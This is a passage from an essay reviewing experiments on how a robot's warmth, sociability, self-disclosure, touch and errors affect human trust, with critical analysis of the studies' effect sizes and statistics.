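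The partner was a robot called FACE, which had a very realistic woman's head, a plain box with a loudspeaker, or the actress who had recorded the voice for both. Before the student chose, the partner spoke a short message. Half of the messages contained a promise, such as "I will roll the dice", and the rest, such as "Good luck!", did not.

Students stayed in 80% of the time with the robot, 77% with the box and 60% with the actress. This is poor evidence that people trust robots more than humans, because the actress had to wear the robot's hair and clothes and keep her face still. Students rated her human-likeness at only 4.96 out of 7.

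A promise had no clear effect with any of the partners. With the robot, 84% stayed in after a promise and 76% after an empty message. The figures were 79% and 74% for the box, and 68% and 54% for the actress. For the three groups combined, they were about 78% and 68%, a gap that could still be due to chance.

Cominelli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a robot's promise raises trust among people who see the robot as very human-like. All 10 such people who heard a promise stayed in, compared with 11 of the 13 who heard an empty message, so the finding for the robot depends on the two people who didn't stay in. One of the two statistical tests missed the usual threshold for significance, even though it was a test only for an increase. The students also rated human-likeness after the game, so the promise may have affected who was in this group. The pattern was stronger with the actress,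 where 86% of those who found her human-like stayed in after a promise and 53% after an empty message. It's reasonable to hypothesize that a promise works only when it seems to come from someone who could be ashamed of breaking it, but this experiment provides little evidence of that for robots.

### Shared interests and a friendly manner

In all these games, the researchers varied the evidence about the machine's aims. They did not make the AI partner chattier or give the puzzle computer a kinder voice. Yet they mostly describe their results as effects of warmth, which ordinarily suggests smiles and sympathy.

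"Warmth" can mean that a machine's aims fit the user's, or that it speaks and behaves in a friendly manner. Either can exist without the other, as in a gruff doctor who has her patient's interests at heart or a charming salesman who ignores his customer's. McKee and colleagues use the first sense, defining warmth as how far another's goals and interests align with one's own. Samson and Zaleskiewicz also use it in this sense when they advise designers to increase the perceived warmth of AI. Their experiment didn't test the effect of a friendlier manner, such as using more exclamation marks.

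The psychological theory behind this work also treats trustworthiness as part of warmth. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) lists it alongside friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and morality. This explains why Samson and Zaleskiewicz included "trustworthy" in their check on warmth. But it also means the check can't show whether anyone found the AI friendly, because a partner that wants what is best for you seems trustworthy whether or not it seems friendly.

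Experiments with advice-giving robots tend to vary the robot's aims and manner together. Christoforakos and colleagues showed people one-minute videos of the robot Pepper taking part in a shell game, in which one player hides an object under one of three shells and shuffles them. In their first study, with 155 participants, the robot guessed where the object was and was right either three times out of four or one time out of four. In the second, with 157 participants, it advised a human player on where the object was.

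The warm robot in the second study sympathised when the player lost the first round, gave correct advice in the next two, and cheered when the player won. The cold robot belittled the player for losing and then offered to help. The player followed its misleading advice and lost, and the robot gloated. In the last round the player ignored the robot and won, and the robot sulked.

Participants then answered questions about two kinds of trust. *Anticipated trust* was their faith that the system would give the best solution when they were unsure, rated from 1 to 7. *Attributed trustworthiness* was how well words such as "honest" and "unbiased" described the robot, rated from 1 to 5. The effect sizes below are rough calculations from the published averages and spreads.

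| What varied | Anticipated trust | Attributed trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (high or low) | 3.03 or 2.10 (*d* about 0.8) | 3.23 or 2.70 (*d* about 0.65) |
| Warmth (high or low) | 3.40 or 2.90 (*d* about 0.35) | 3.37 or 2.22 (*d* about 1.3) |

Warmth had a very large effect on whether people called the robot trustworthy and a much smaller one on whether they would have faith in its answers. Competence had a larger effect on faith in the robot's answers than on whether people called it trustworthy, but the difference was smaller than for warmth. Whether warmth appears to matter more than competence therefore depends on which measure is reported.

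The largest effect is also the least surprising, because participants saw the cold robot deceive someone and were then asked whether it was honest. Christoforakos and colleagues tried to keep the measures of warmth and trustworthiness separate by removing "trustworthy" from the warmth questions and "well-intentioned" from the trustworthiness questions, but they kept the question about honesty. The cold robot's advice was wrong both times and the warm robot's was right both times, so participants had good reason to trust the cold robot less even if they ignored its gloating. We can't tell from the video how they would have judged a robot that gloated but told the truth.

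The small drop in anticipated trust is more surprising. The cold robot scored 2.90, while the poor guesser in the first study scored 2.10. The two studies used different samples and videos, so this comparison is rough. The cold robot may have scored higher because it seemed to know where the object was, and participants may have thought such a robot would be useful if it were on their side.

In both studies, giving Pepper a name, voice and gestures in some of the videos made no detectable difference to either kind of trust and did not strengthen the effects of competence or warmth. These features didn't clearly make the robot seem warmer either. The test was fairly weak, since the robot had the same body throughout and the features raised ratings of human-likeness by only about half a point out of 5. Pooled results from many experiments are a better guide to the effects of human-like design.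 Still, a voice and a name are among the easiest ways to make a machine seem sociable, and here they affected trust much less than whether the robot took the player's side.

### A kind robot that knows very little

In a Tokyo experiment reported in *Trust in Robots* (Anzabi, 2024), 110 international students talked with NAO, a small humanoid robot, for about 15 minutes about Covid-19 and vaccination. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot's replies. The benevolent version expressed concern, offered help, nodded and kept eye contact. The non-benevolent version looked away, called vaccination a waste of time and money, and told students who had felt lonely that they were being too sensitive. The competent version gave detailed facts, while the incompetent version got facts wrong or said it didn't know.

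Students rated their trust on seven-point scales before and after the conversation, and the average changes were as follows:

| Robot | Change in affective trust | Change in cognitive trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent and competent | +0.69 | +0.59 |
| Benevolent but incompetent | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| Competent but not benevolent | +0.07 | +0.23 |
| Neither | −0.13 | −0.35 |

Benevolence raised affective trust by about three-quarters of a point on average, and competence hardly changed it. Their average effects on cognitive trust were similar, roughly 0.5 for benevolence and 0.4 for competence. In the journal version of the study, *Influence of Social Robots' Benevolence and Competence on Perceived Trust*, Anzabi and Umemuro (2023) report that competence did not significantly influence cognitive trust. This holds for the two benevolent robots, but competence made a difference of 0.58 between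 the two non-benevolent robots, which the thesis reports as statistically significant.

The most worrying result, in the second row of the table, is that a robot that was kind but ignorant or wrong about a health matter still gained cognitive trust, which is meant to reflect competence and reliability. Its final score was slightly higher than that of the knowledgeable but unkind robot, although the difference could be due to chance. If the pattern holds, kindness can make a source of information seem more reliable than it is.

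But the unkind robot also gave bad health advice, which made the comparison unfair. In one version it recited accurate statistics about how well vaccines work and then called vaccination pointless, which might reasonably make a listener doubt its competence. The difference in benevolence was also easier to notice than the difference in competence. In a trial run with 20 students, the kind and unkind robots differed by 3.9 points in rated benevolence, while the informed and uninformed robots differed by only 2.4 in rated competence. A stronger contrast in knowledge might have changed which quality seemed to matter more.

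In their comments, some students made the two judgments separately. One said that the kind, well-informed robot seemed to care about their feelings, like a psychologist, but had given no helpful advice. Another trusted its health information but was unsure about taking personal emotional advice from it.

### Changing the manner and little else

Testing the effect of friendliness requires two machines that do the same work equally well but differ in how friendly they act. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) came close to this in *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*. In their online experiment, 373 Italians directed the robot NAO, shown in video clips, as it built a tower from four pieces. The agreeable robot stood up, gestured, made eye contact and said things like "It's great working together!" The disagreeable one stayed seated, spoke slowly and complained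 that moving the pieces was boring. Each robot completed the tower in some versions and failed in others, and some versions took the initiative by moving pieces the participant hadn't yet asked for.

The agreeable robot scored much higher than the disagreeable one on affective trust, 4.01 out of 6 against 2.95, but its manner made no detectable difference to cognitive trust. Participants also said how much of a new tower they would delegate to the robot, and the agreeable robot had no overall advantage. Its published scores average about 3.15 on a five-point scale, slightly below the disagreeable robot's 3.3. Success at the task raised all three measures, with an effect size of 1.72 for cognitive trust and 0.88 for delegation.

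Even the rise in affective trust is hard to interpret. On the affective trust scale, participants rated how friendly, pleasant and protective the robot was, and how well it worked with them. A robot that says it enjoys working with someone will score higher on friendliness than one that says it is bored, whether or not anyone trusts it more. Participants with higher affective trust were also no more willing to delegate once the analysis controlled for cognitive trust.

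The robot's manner did affect how participants responded to its initiative. When the agreeable robot took the initiative, participants delegated more to it afterwards if it had succeeded and less if it had failed. With the disagreeable robot, initiative made no clear difference. Cantucci and colleagues hadn't predicted this particular pattern, so it needs replicating.

Researchers disagree about whether competence, in turn, influences affective trust. Cantucci and colleagues found that it does, with successful robots scoring 3.86 and failing ones 3.10. Manor, Parush and Erel found that a more competent robot gained more cognitive trust but no more affective trust, which agrees with the Tokyo results. The scales may explain some of the disagreement, since a robot that fails to build a tower will probably score badly on working well together.

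Money games provide better evidence that a friendly tone affects trust. In *If your device could smile* (2020), people played an investment game, a form of the trust game, with a virtual agent that either repaid their trust or did not. They trusted the agent more when it sounded as if it was smiling. No one had told them that a smiling agent meant well, so here the sound of the voice itself affected their behaviour.

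This result is compatible with the tower result. In a money game, the other player's intentions matter most, and a cheerful voice is weak evidence of them. Someone who has just watched a robot drop or place four pieces has much better evidence about whether it can build another tower. A friendly manner should therefore affect trust most when people have little other evidence. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier work consistent with this, in which warmth nudged people who were very uncertain towards accepting an AI's answers.

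People rarely mention a machine's warmth as an influence on them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, only 7 of about 200 participants mentioned warmth in their written answers. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour, including one who said its enthusiasm had helped to win their trust. The other four counted it against the chatbot, and one complained that it was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". People are often poor judges of what influences them, so warmth may also have affected participants who didn't mention it.

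## Experiments that try to create closeness

In most experiments on apparent goodwill, people watch a machine or play a game with it, and have little reason to feel close to it. Other researchers have tried to create closeness using methods that work between people. Their robots tell personal stories, listen attentively, remember earlier conversations or touch people. If closeness makes people trust a machine in general, they should see it as more competent as well as kinder. But a rise in perceived competence isn't good evidence of this if the friendlier machine was also more helpful, as it was in several of these experiments.

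### Exchanging personal stories

Two strangers can grow close in a single sitting if they take turns answering questions that get gradually more personal. Psychologists call this exercise *fast friendship* and have used it to reduce anxiety between members of different ethnic groups. Researchers in Türkiye adapted it for the robot Pepper, which they renamed Doğa and controlled from another room. Doğa and the participant took turns asking each other five questions. Doğa asked everyone the same questions, while participants chose theirs from a list of eight and heard scripted answers.

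In the first experiment, 52 students did the exercise and 51 filled in a questionnaire without meeting the robot. Because of a technical error, only 49 students answered the trust questions. Those who had talked with Doğa trusted robots more, with an effect size of roughly 0.7 (*p* = 0.023). This comparison can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of simply meeting a robot.

A second experiment, with 148 adults from the wider community, added a group who spent a couple of minutes in a room with Doğa standing silently in front of them. They trusted robots no more than people who had never seen Doğa, whereas the conversation raised trust by about one point on a seven-point scale. Seeing the robot was therefore not enough, but it is still unclear whether the personal questions mattered, because no group had an ordinary conversation with Doğa. Talking about the weather or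 films, for example, might have raised trust just as much.

The trust questions were also mostly about confiding in robots. They covered willingness to share personal information with a robot and to trust it as much as any other person. Someone who has just told a robot personal things without coming to harm might reasonably feel able to do it again, but that is little evidence of whether they would believe the robot about a medicine. The questions also concerned robots in general, so the higher scores might reflect a better opinion of robots more than a friendship with Doğa. However, the exercise did not clearly reduce anxiety about robots in either experiment, and in the second it did not directly improve people's overall attitude to social robots.

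In a Tokyo experiment by Anzabi, 66 Japanese students each spent six or seven minutes with the robot Pepper, and only the robot disclosed anything. One group heard an invented happy story about Pepper working as a waiter, in which customers welcomed it and children were delighted to see it. Another heard a sad version, in which the children were scared and the customers aggressive. The third group heard general and technical information about the robot.

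Afterwards, affective trust averaged 4.49 out of 7 with the happy story, 3.55 with the sad one and 3.62 with the technical description. Cognitive trust averaged 4.26, 3.73 and 4.01, in the same order. Compared with the technical description, the happy story raised affective trust but did not clearly raise cognitive trust (*p* = 0.243), and the sad story raised neither.

If disclosure itself created trust, the sad story should have worked too, since people usually expose more of themselves by admitting to a painful experience than by reporting a success. A simpler explanation is that Pepper seemed better at its job as a waiter when it described customers who were pleased to see it than when it described frightening children. The happy story may also have improved participants' moods, and so raised their ratings. Either way, the experiment supports telling people pleasant things about a robot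 more than it supports having the robot confide in them.

People can also feel close to a partner they have never talked to. Szczuka, Dubé and colleagues (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, showed 307 people the dating profile of a possible partner, with ten answers to a closeness exercise. A language model had written all the answers, but the researchers presented the partner as either a human or an AI. This label did not significantly affect how close people felt to the partner or their intimate interest in them, but the perceived quality and human-likeness of the answers mattered.

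The label seems to matter more in some other settings. *Can a Chatbot Comfort Humans?* (2021) describes an online experiment on supportive messages to people under stress and concludes that whether people think the sender is a human or a computer might matter more than what the message says. Perhaps people can enjoy a well-written profile whoever wrote it, but want comfort from someone who could feel concern for them. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. The dating experiment does suggest that people can report high closeness without any shared history, so a high closeness score is weak evidence of a bond. The researchers did not report whether the readers would have trusted the partner with anything.

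### Listening well

Anzabi also tested whether people trust a robot more when it listens well. NAO talked with 120 international students for about 8 to 12 minutes about their lives in Japan, while an experimenter behind a partition controlled its replies. There were four versions of the robot, with 30 students each:

- The *inattentive* robot looked away, checked an imaginary watch and said things like "I was distracted".
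- The *attentive* robot kept eye contact, nodded, asked follow-up questions and summarised what the student had said.
- The *empathic* robot did all this and also responded to feelings, with remarks such as "Glad to hear that" and gestures that expressed happiness or sadness.
- The *words-only* robot made the same remarks as the empathic one and kept eye contact, but otherwise stayed still.

Students rated their trust before and after the conversation. The average changes, on seven-point scales, were:

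| Robot | Change in affective trust | Change in cognitive trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | −0.57 | −0.52 |
| Attentive | +0.63 | +0.12 |
| Empathic | +1.63 | +0.48 |
| Words-only | +0.69 | +0.31 |

The inattentive robot lost both affective and cognitive trust, but it also kept asking students to repeat themselves and sometimes contradicted them, so a student could reasonably conclude that it was incompetent as well as rude. The comparison between the attentive and empathic robots is more useful, because both followed the conversation. Empathy added a full point of affective trust (*d* = 0.90). It also added about a third of a point of cognitive trust, but chance could explain that difference.

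Gestures seem to have mattered as much as sympathetic words. The words-only robot said the same things as the empathic one but gained 0.94 points less affective trust. It did about as well as the attentive robot, which used gestures but made no sympathetic remarks. A designer who can change only a robot's script can therefore expect a smaller benefit than the empathic robot achieved.

Some of the sympathy was also false. The empathic robot was scripted to say that it had many Japanese friends and had been through the same experience as the student. Several students had doubts, including one who thought NAO seemed to care about their words but did not know whether it had really understood them. Only the person choosing the robot's replies had understood them.

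*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) studied a robot that had to recognize speech itself, without a hidden operator. At a Canadian university, 29 people worked with Misty, a small mobile robot, to find a missing laboratory robot. They first had to identify the thief among 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. Then they tried to locate the missing robot from technical logs, with Misty's help if they wanted it. A *responsive* version of Misty offered encouragement, acknowledged frustration and volunteered help when people seemed stuck. A *neutral* version gave basic guidance and answered direct questions.

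Heron and Lau's main analysis left out five sessions that broke down because the robot could not make out what people said in more than 60% of the exchanges. Among the other 24 people, trust in the responsive robot averaged 67 out of 100 on one questionnaire, against 39 for the neutral robot. On another, the averages were 77 and 59. Overall task accuracy was similar, at 66% and 60%.

Heron and Lau suggest that the quality of the interaction shaped trust more than success at the task did, which is possible, but the responsive robot also gave better help. According to their coding of the transcripts, it gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral robot, reasoned about the problem in 37%, compared with 12%, and made unhelpful contributions in only 2%, compared with 8%. Nine of its 14 partners named the right suspect, compared with three of the neutral robot's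 10, although with so few people that gap could be due to chance. Anyone who noticed these differences had good reason to rate the responsive robot as more reliable.

The trust advantage is also less certain than the main analysis suggests. When Heron and Lau included all 29 people, it shrank to about 7 points on each questionnaire, and the plausible range for each included zero. They point out that a robot can't adapt to someone it can't understand, so the benefit would be expected to disappear in the failed sessions. But home users will have failed conversations too, so designers need to know the average effect with those included. The experiment was a pilot, and because of missed appointments, people were not assigned to the two robots fully at random.

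### Remembering earlier conversations

In *What's on your mind?*, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) gave a robot called Navel several sociable features, including memory of what people had told it earlier, and measured trust repeatedly. Their 40 participants, mostly students and recent graduates recruited through personal networks, each had three conversations of four or five minutes with Navel in a session that lasted about 45 minutes.

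Navel presented itself as a research assistant exploring a new deck of fortune-telling cards. In each round, the participant described a personal concern and drew a card on a screen. The robot then explained the card's symbols, suggested how they might apply to the concern, and asked questions. The researchers chose this task because it required people to reveal something personal while the robot displayed knowledge and reasoning. The draw was rigged so that everyone saw the same cards in the same order. The robot also followed the same basic script with everyone, and a language model connected the script to what each person had said.

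Half of the participants met a sociable version of the robot Navel, which had lively facial expressions, spoke warmly, used their name and referred back to earlier topics. The other half met a plain version, which had a neutral face and a distant manner and remembered nothing. After a participant confessed something, the sociable robot might praise "deep and courageous reflections", while the plain one replied "Your reflections are noted."

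Averaged over the three rounds, trust was as follows:

| | Sociable robot | Plain robot | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 5.07 | 4.36 | 0.009 |
| Cognitive trust | 4.63 | 4.30 | 0.087 |

The sociable robot clearly gained more affective trust, but the result for cognitive trust is ambiguous. By a rough calculation, the true difference in cognitive trust could be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.7, so the sociable manner might have had no effect, or might have raised cognitive trust as much as it appeared to raise affective trust. Ning and colleagues count the result as support for their prediction that a sociable manner raises cognitive trust, but a *p*-value of 0.087 is weak evidence for it.

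Affective trust also rose over time, from 4.51 after the first round to 4.86 after the third, while cognitive trust showed no clear change. Ning and colleagues conclude that cognitive trust develops early and affective trust more gradually, as the models of Lewicki and Rousseau suggest for people. The finding would be important because few experiments have tested those models with robots, but the evidence for it is weak.

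The study tested each kind of trust separately, found a significant rise in one but not in cognitive trust (*p* = 0.093), and concluded that the two grow differently. But it never tested whether the two changes differed from each other. One change can be significant and the other not, even when the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. Cognitive trust may well have risen too.

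The evidence for the rise in affective trust is weaker than the paper states. The overall test gave an *F* statistic of 3.511, with a printed *p*-value of 0.010. But with three rounds and 40 people in two groups, the test has 2 and 76 degrees of freedom, so the *p*-value should be about 0.035. The same calculation reproduces the printed value for cognitive trust, so the mistake seems confined to this figure. It may be a copying error, because 0.010 is also the value printed for the direct comparison of the first and third rounds. A *p*-value of 0.035 is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but not by much.

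Participants first rated their trust in Navel after the first conversation, so it is unclear whether cognitive trust rose sharply during those five minutes or was already at that level when they arrived. The cards also always came in the same order, so a more appealing third card could have produced some of the later rise in affective trust. Ning and colleagues found no sign that people's trust in the cards changed from round to round, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

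The experiment provides even weaker evidence about memory. Neither robot had an earlier conversation to refer to in the first round, so if memory made an important difference, the sociable robot's advantage should have grown in later rounds. Ning and colleagues found no significant sign of this (*p* = 0.170), although 20 people per group is too few for a good test. Some participants mentioned the robot's memory as a reason for their affective trust, but they also mentioned its use of their name and its displays of emotion. An experiment on memory would need to compare two equally warm robots, only one of which remembers earlier conversations.

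Participants also became more certain of their trust ratings as the session went on, mostly between the first and second rounds. They were more certain of their affective trust when the robot was sociable. Some growth in certainty is natural with practice. But the cards could not reveal anything, and Navel's interpretations were vague enough to suit almost anyone, so a few more minutes of conversation gave people little evidence about whether its advice was good.

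### A smaller effect on belief in competence

Three of these comparisons used similar questionnaires for affective and cognitive trust, and in each the two robots were meant to be about equally competent. The figures for the listening robots are Anzabi's own, and the others are rough calculations from the published averages and spreads:

| Comparison | Effect on affective trust (*d*) | Effect on cognitive trust (*d*) |
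|---|---|---|
| Empathic or attentive listening (Anzabi) | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Sociable or plain manner (Ning and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Happy story or technical description (Anzabi) | 0.76 | 0.35 |

None of the effects on cognitive trust was statistically significant on its own, but all were in the same direction, and each was roughly half as large as the effect on affective trust. This pattern fits a modest real effect better than no effect. The experiments were too small to detect a modest effect reliably. With 30 people per group, as in the listening study, an experiment has only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5.

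A modest effect could arise in at least two ways. Ning and colleagues suggest that social cues make a robot's existing competence easier to notice, in which case the extra trust could be deserved. Alternatively, people who like a robot may rate it more highly on everything, including qualities they have had no chance to judge. Both would produce the same questionnaire scores. Researchers could distinguish them by having the warm robot give a mixture of good and bad advice. If warmth helps people notice competence, they should get better at telling the good advice from the bad, whereas if it makes them more favourable in general, they should accept more of both.

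### Touch

Between people, a comforting touch can lower heart rate, blood pressure and cortisol levels. Scimex's *In these lonely times, the touch of a robot hand* describes an experiment by Hoffman and Krämer that tested a robot's touch. Forty-eight students had a counselling conversation with the robot NAO, which briefly patted some of them on the back of the hand, as if on impulse. Most of the students it patted smiled and laughed. Ellwood's *A pat on the hand from a humanoid robot boosts positive feelings* (2021) reports that they also felt better during the conversation and were more likely to do what the robot asked.

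This is one of the few experiments on creating closeness that measured people's behaviour. But doing what a robot asks is different from relying on it. A person may agree to a request out of politeness or good humour, without holding any particular belief about the robot, whereas following its advice on a medicine requires some belief that the advice is correct.

Research on touch and trust gives mixed results. *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch* (Valori, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which people who held a robot's hand during a frightening video trusted it more if the hand was warm than if it was cold. Older adults reported more trust in a robot that touched them while helping with a task, but only if it made no mistakes. This suggests that touch adds to the effect of good performance but can't replace it. In another study, touch softened people's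 reactions when a robot treated them unfairly in a bargaining game, which may not benefit them.

In an online study by Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), 163 people judged a robot caregiver. They saw the robot as warmer and more competent if it touched the patient, but preferred touch with a practical purpose to touch meant as affection. None of the participants felt the robot's hand themselves, so they may have been judging the appearance of good care more than the experience of receiving it.

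In a Dutch experiment, a robot tried to soothe 67 people while they watched a thrilling film. The researchers tried beforehand to establish a bond between the robot and some of the participants, and the robot touched only some participants during the film. They thought they had created a superficial bond, but found no support for any of their predictions, including the one about stress. Each group had only about 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, if a few minutes of acquaintance greatly changed the effect of a robot's touch, there should have been some sign of it.

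### Caring for the robot

People also form bonds by giving care, as parents do with infants. An owner could become just as devoted to a robot that needs feeding, charging or comforting, without relying on it for security. Caring for a robot should therefore increase trust in its competence less than any other way of creating closeness, and the robot's neediness might even make it seem less capable.

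Valori and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this. They showed 152 people comic strips in which one character was sad and another offered a comforting touch, which the sad character then returned. Readers found a human equally trustworthy whether giving or needing comfort. They found the robot less trustworthy than the human in both roles, especially when it needed comfort. They rated the robot and the human most differently on ability. One reason may be that sadness is normal for a person, while a sad robot looks faulty or makes no sense. Readers generally more inclined to trust technology saw less difference between the robot and the human.

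These readers were only spectators, and looking after a robot for a week could create a tie that reading a comic strip does not. Some evidence suggests that giving affection to a robot benefits the giver. Valori and colleagues cite a study in which touching a robot reduced people's pain and improved their mood. The benefit came from the touching itself and did not depend on believing that the robot was reliable.

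The effect of care from machine to person is clearer. In *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust*, Tsumura and Yamada (2025) gave 392 people an impossible typing task, 150 random letters in 50 seconds, alongside four on-screen agents. When one agent finished the remaining letters for them, people's trust in it and empathy for it rose. The rise in trust is unsurprising, because such help is evidence of competence as well as kindness.

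More surprisingly, the goodwill also spread to similar-looking agents that had not helped. People barely distinguished between the agents, even when each had its own colour, so they had not bonded with a particular one. This could be useful to a company that sells many identical robots, but it also means that one good experience might lead a user to trust a different machine that has not earned it.

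### Feeling calmer and standing closer

Most of these experiments relied on what people said about their feelings. Van Minkelen and Konijn also measured heart rate in two field studies published in 2026. Participants did a stressful task and then talked with an autonomous humanoid robot that tried to comfort them. The researchers varied how human-like the robot's design was and which kinds of interaction it offered.

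People felt less stressed after talking with any version of the robot, but their heart rate did not fall. Van Minkelen and Konijn suggest that the robot helped people see the situation differently, so that they felt comforted even though their bodies had not calmed down. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without a robot, so people may have felt better simply because the stressful task was over.

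By Khan's bodily standard, the heart-rate result shows no sign of a bond, while a questionnaire about comfort would suggest that the robot had some effect. Heart rate is also an imperfect measure, because talking to a robot for the first time can be exciting, and excitement raises the pulse, which could hide a calming effect. A fair test would compare the comforting robot with an equally novel robot that talked about something neutral.

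The robot's design also made no difference to how strongly people said they had bonded with it, but their general openness to touch did predict this. Because some of the variation in these scores comes from the people themselves, experimenters can only partly control bonding through the robot's design.

Distance is another measure that doesn't require asking people about their feelings. The shrinking distance in Miller and colleagues' household-robot study could be a sign of growing closeness, as Khan proposes, but in a first meeting there is a more practical explanation. People have to judge whether an approaching robot will stop in time, and each safe approach gives them better evidence that it will. The change may therefore reflect cognitive trust in the robot's brakes, and the same person might stay just as close to a vacuum cleaner that stopped reliably. Distance would be better evidence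 of a bond once people had stopped worrying about collisions, for example if they chose to sit beside the robot when it was switched off.

### What a single session can show

Short experiments are good for finding out which features change people's first impressions. Random assignment let Anzabi conclude that gestures raised affective trust, which a survey of robot owners could not have established. Short experiments can also capture the start of a relationship, which matters because people who dislike a robot on the first day may not use it again.

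A social bond, though, takes longer to form and become visible, and one sign of it, missing the robot, can't appear while the robot is still in the room. Some of Ning and colleagues' participants said the conversations were too short and shallow for an emotional bond. Three conversations in an afternoon are technically repeated contact, but they leave no time for the novelty to wear off, as it did for the woman who noticed her Hyodol doll repeating itself, or for the kind of attachment that can develop over months.

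When affective trust rises by a point after ten minutes with a robot, the most likely explanation is that the robot made a good impression. That impression might be the start of a bond, or it might fade within days. If it fades, the experiments with the largest effects could be poor predictors of which robots people will still care about a year later.

Researchers could learn more from the same hour by adding two short tests at the end. The first, Khan and Blagrove's test of preference, would offer participants another conversation with either the same robot or an identical one they had never met. In the second, the robot would answer a factual question, and participants could look up the answer themselves before responding, with a small prize for getting it right. Someone who chooses the same robot but still looks up the answer has shown a preference for it without much reliance on its knowledge.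 A questionnaire about affective trust would probably not separate the two.

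## What bonding does to trust after a machine fails

Suppose the widow's doll announces her evening pill at noon. Because she is fond of it, she might blame a flat battery and keep trusting its reminders. Or she might feel let down, as she would by a careless grandchild, and lose more trust than a neighbour who thinks of the same doll as an alarm clock. Khan's theory of buffering predicts the forgiving response, while Holton's view of betrayal suggests the greater loss of trust.

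Both predictions can come true at once, depending on what researchers measure. If the widow's trust falls from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale and her neighbour's falls from 4 to 3.5, the widow has lost twice as much trust but still has more left. Researchers therefore have to report people's initial trust as well as how much it fell.

A bigger problem is that the main experiments on failure did not study people who had already bonded with the machine. Several compared a human-like machine with a plain one, and participants had usually known their machine for a few hours at most.

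### Advice that gets steadily worse

*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) provides the best-known evidence for forgiveness. In three experiments, participants took advice from a computer, an avatar (an on-screen character) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers declined less, which de Visser and colleagues call *trust resilience*. The difference grew when participants faced more uncertainty. That makes sense, because people who can't tell whether an answer is right have to judge it by who gives it.

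Resilient trust was a problem here because the advice was getting worse and trust should have fallen. In Lee and See's terms, the human-like advisers lowered the resolution of people's trust, meaning that trust changed less in response to changes in the advisers' reliability.

The effect may also be fragile. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, replicated the design with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Their recommendations were all correct at first, then correct 67.5% of the time, then half the time, and finally never. The decline in trust varied by agent, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

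This replication isn't decisive. Every participant dealt with all four agents at all four levels of reliability, which left only about six words for each combination. Participants who had seen one adviser become less reliable may also have expected the same of the next, whatever it looked like. Still, if a human-like adviser strongly protected trust, the replication should have shown some sign of it.

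Other evidence for forgiveness mixes trust with liking or politeness. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes a student project at University College London with a humanoid assistant called BERT2. The project suggested that users would trust an expressive robot more even if it made mistakes, but also that some might lie to the robot to avoid hurting its feelings. Such users might be kind to a robot that makes mistakes without expecting it to do better next time.

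People may like a robot more for its mistakes. In an experiment described in the World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017), participants noticed a faulty robot's errors but rated it more likeable than one that performed perfectly, and not significantly less intelligent. Finding a robot likeable is not a reason to trust it with a task such as sorting someone's medicine.

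### A robot with bad manners

The main evidence for betrayal comes from *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026). De Visser and Frank Krueger worked on both this experiment and *Almost Human*. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled. Half of them met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh", according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. The other half met a motionless Pepper that gave the same scripted answers.

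Each man had three interactions with the robot. They began with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or food. The man then chose which of three items would be most useful for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could revise his ranking. Pepper behaved well in the first two interactions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and defended its choices with illogical reasons.

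Trust in both versions of the robot fell sharply when it made errors. Pepper's influence, meaning how often the men changed a decision to match its suggestion, also fell sharply. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* gives the influence score as 0.25 when the robot behaved well and 0.10 when it made errors, a fall of 60%.

Some of the lost influence may have had little to do with trust. A man who rejects an illogical argument about survival gear may have noticed that the argument is bad. In a cleaner test, Pepper would go back to giving good reasons, and researchers would see whether the men still listened. The errors also came at the end of a long session, when boredom might have made anyone less receptive. Topoglu and colleagues varied the order to check for this and found small effects in the same direction.

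Accounts of the experiment disagree about whether expressiveness made the damage worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot, and compares the experience to a social betrayal. But the researchers themselves write, in an article IMPO reprinted as *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, that errors damaged trust in the robot and its influence whether or not it was expressive. They write that expressiveness did change how the men's brains responded when the robot made an error.

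The researchers' version fits the other details better. The men who reported less trust in the expressive robot were also less influenced by its suggestions, while trust in the motionless robot did not clearly predict its influence. Attitude and behaviour were therefore more closely connected with the expressive robot, which could be true even if both robots lost the same amount of trust on average. Krueger's summary, that a charming robot "pays a steeper price than a plain one", therefore seems too strong.

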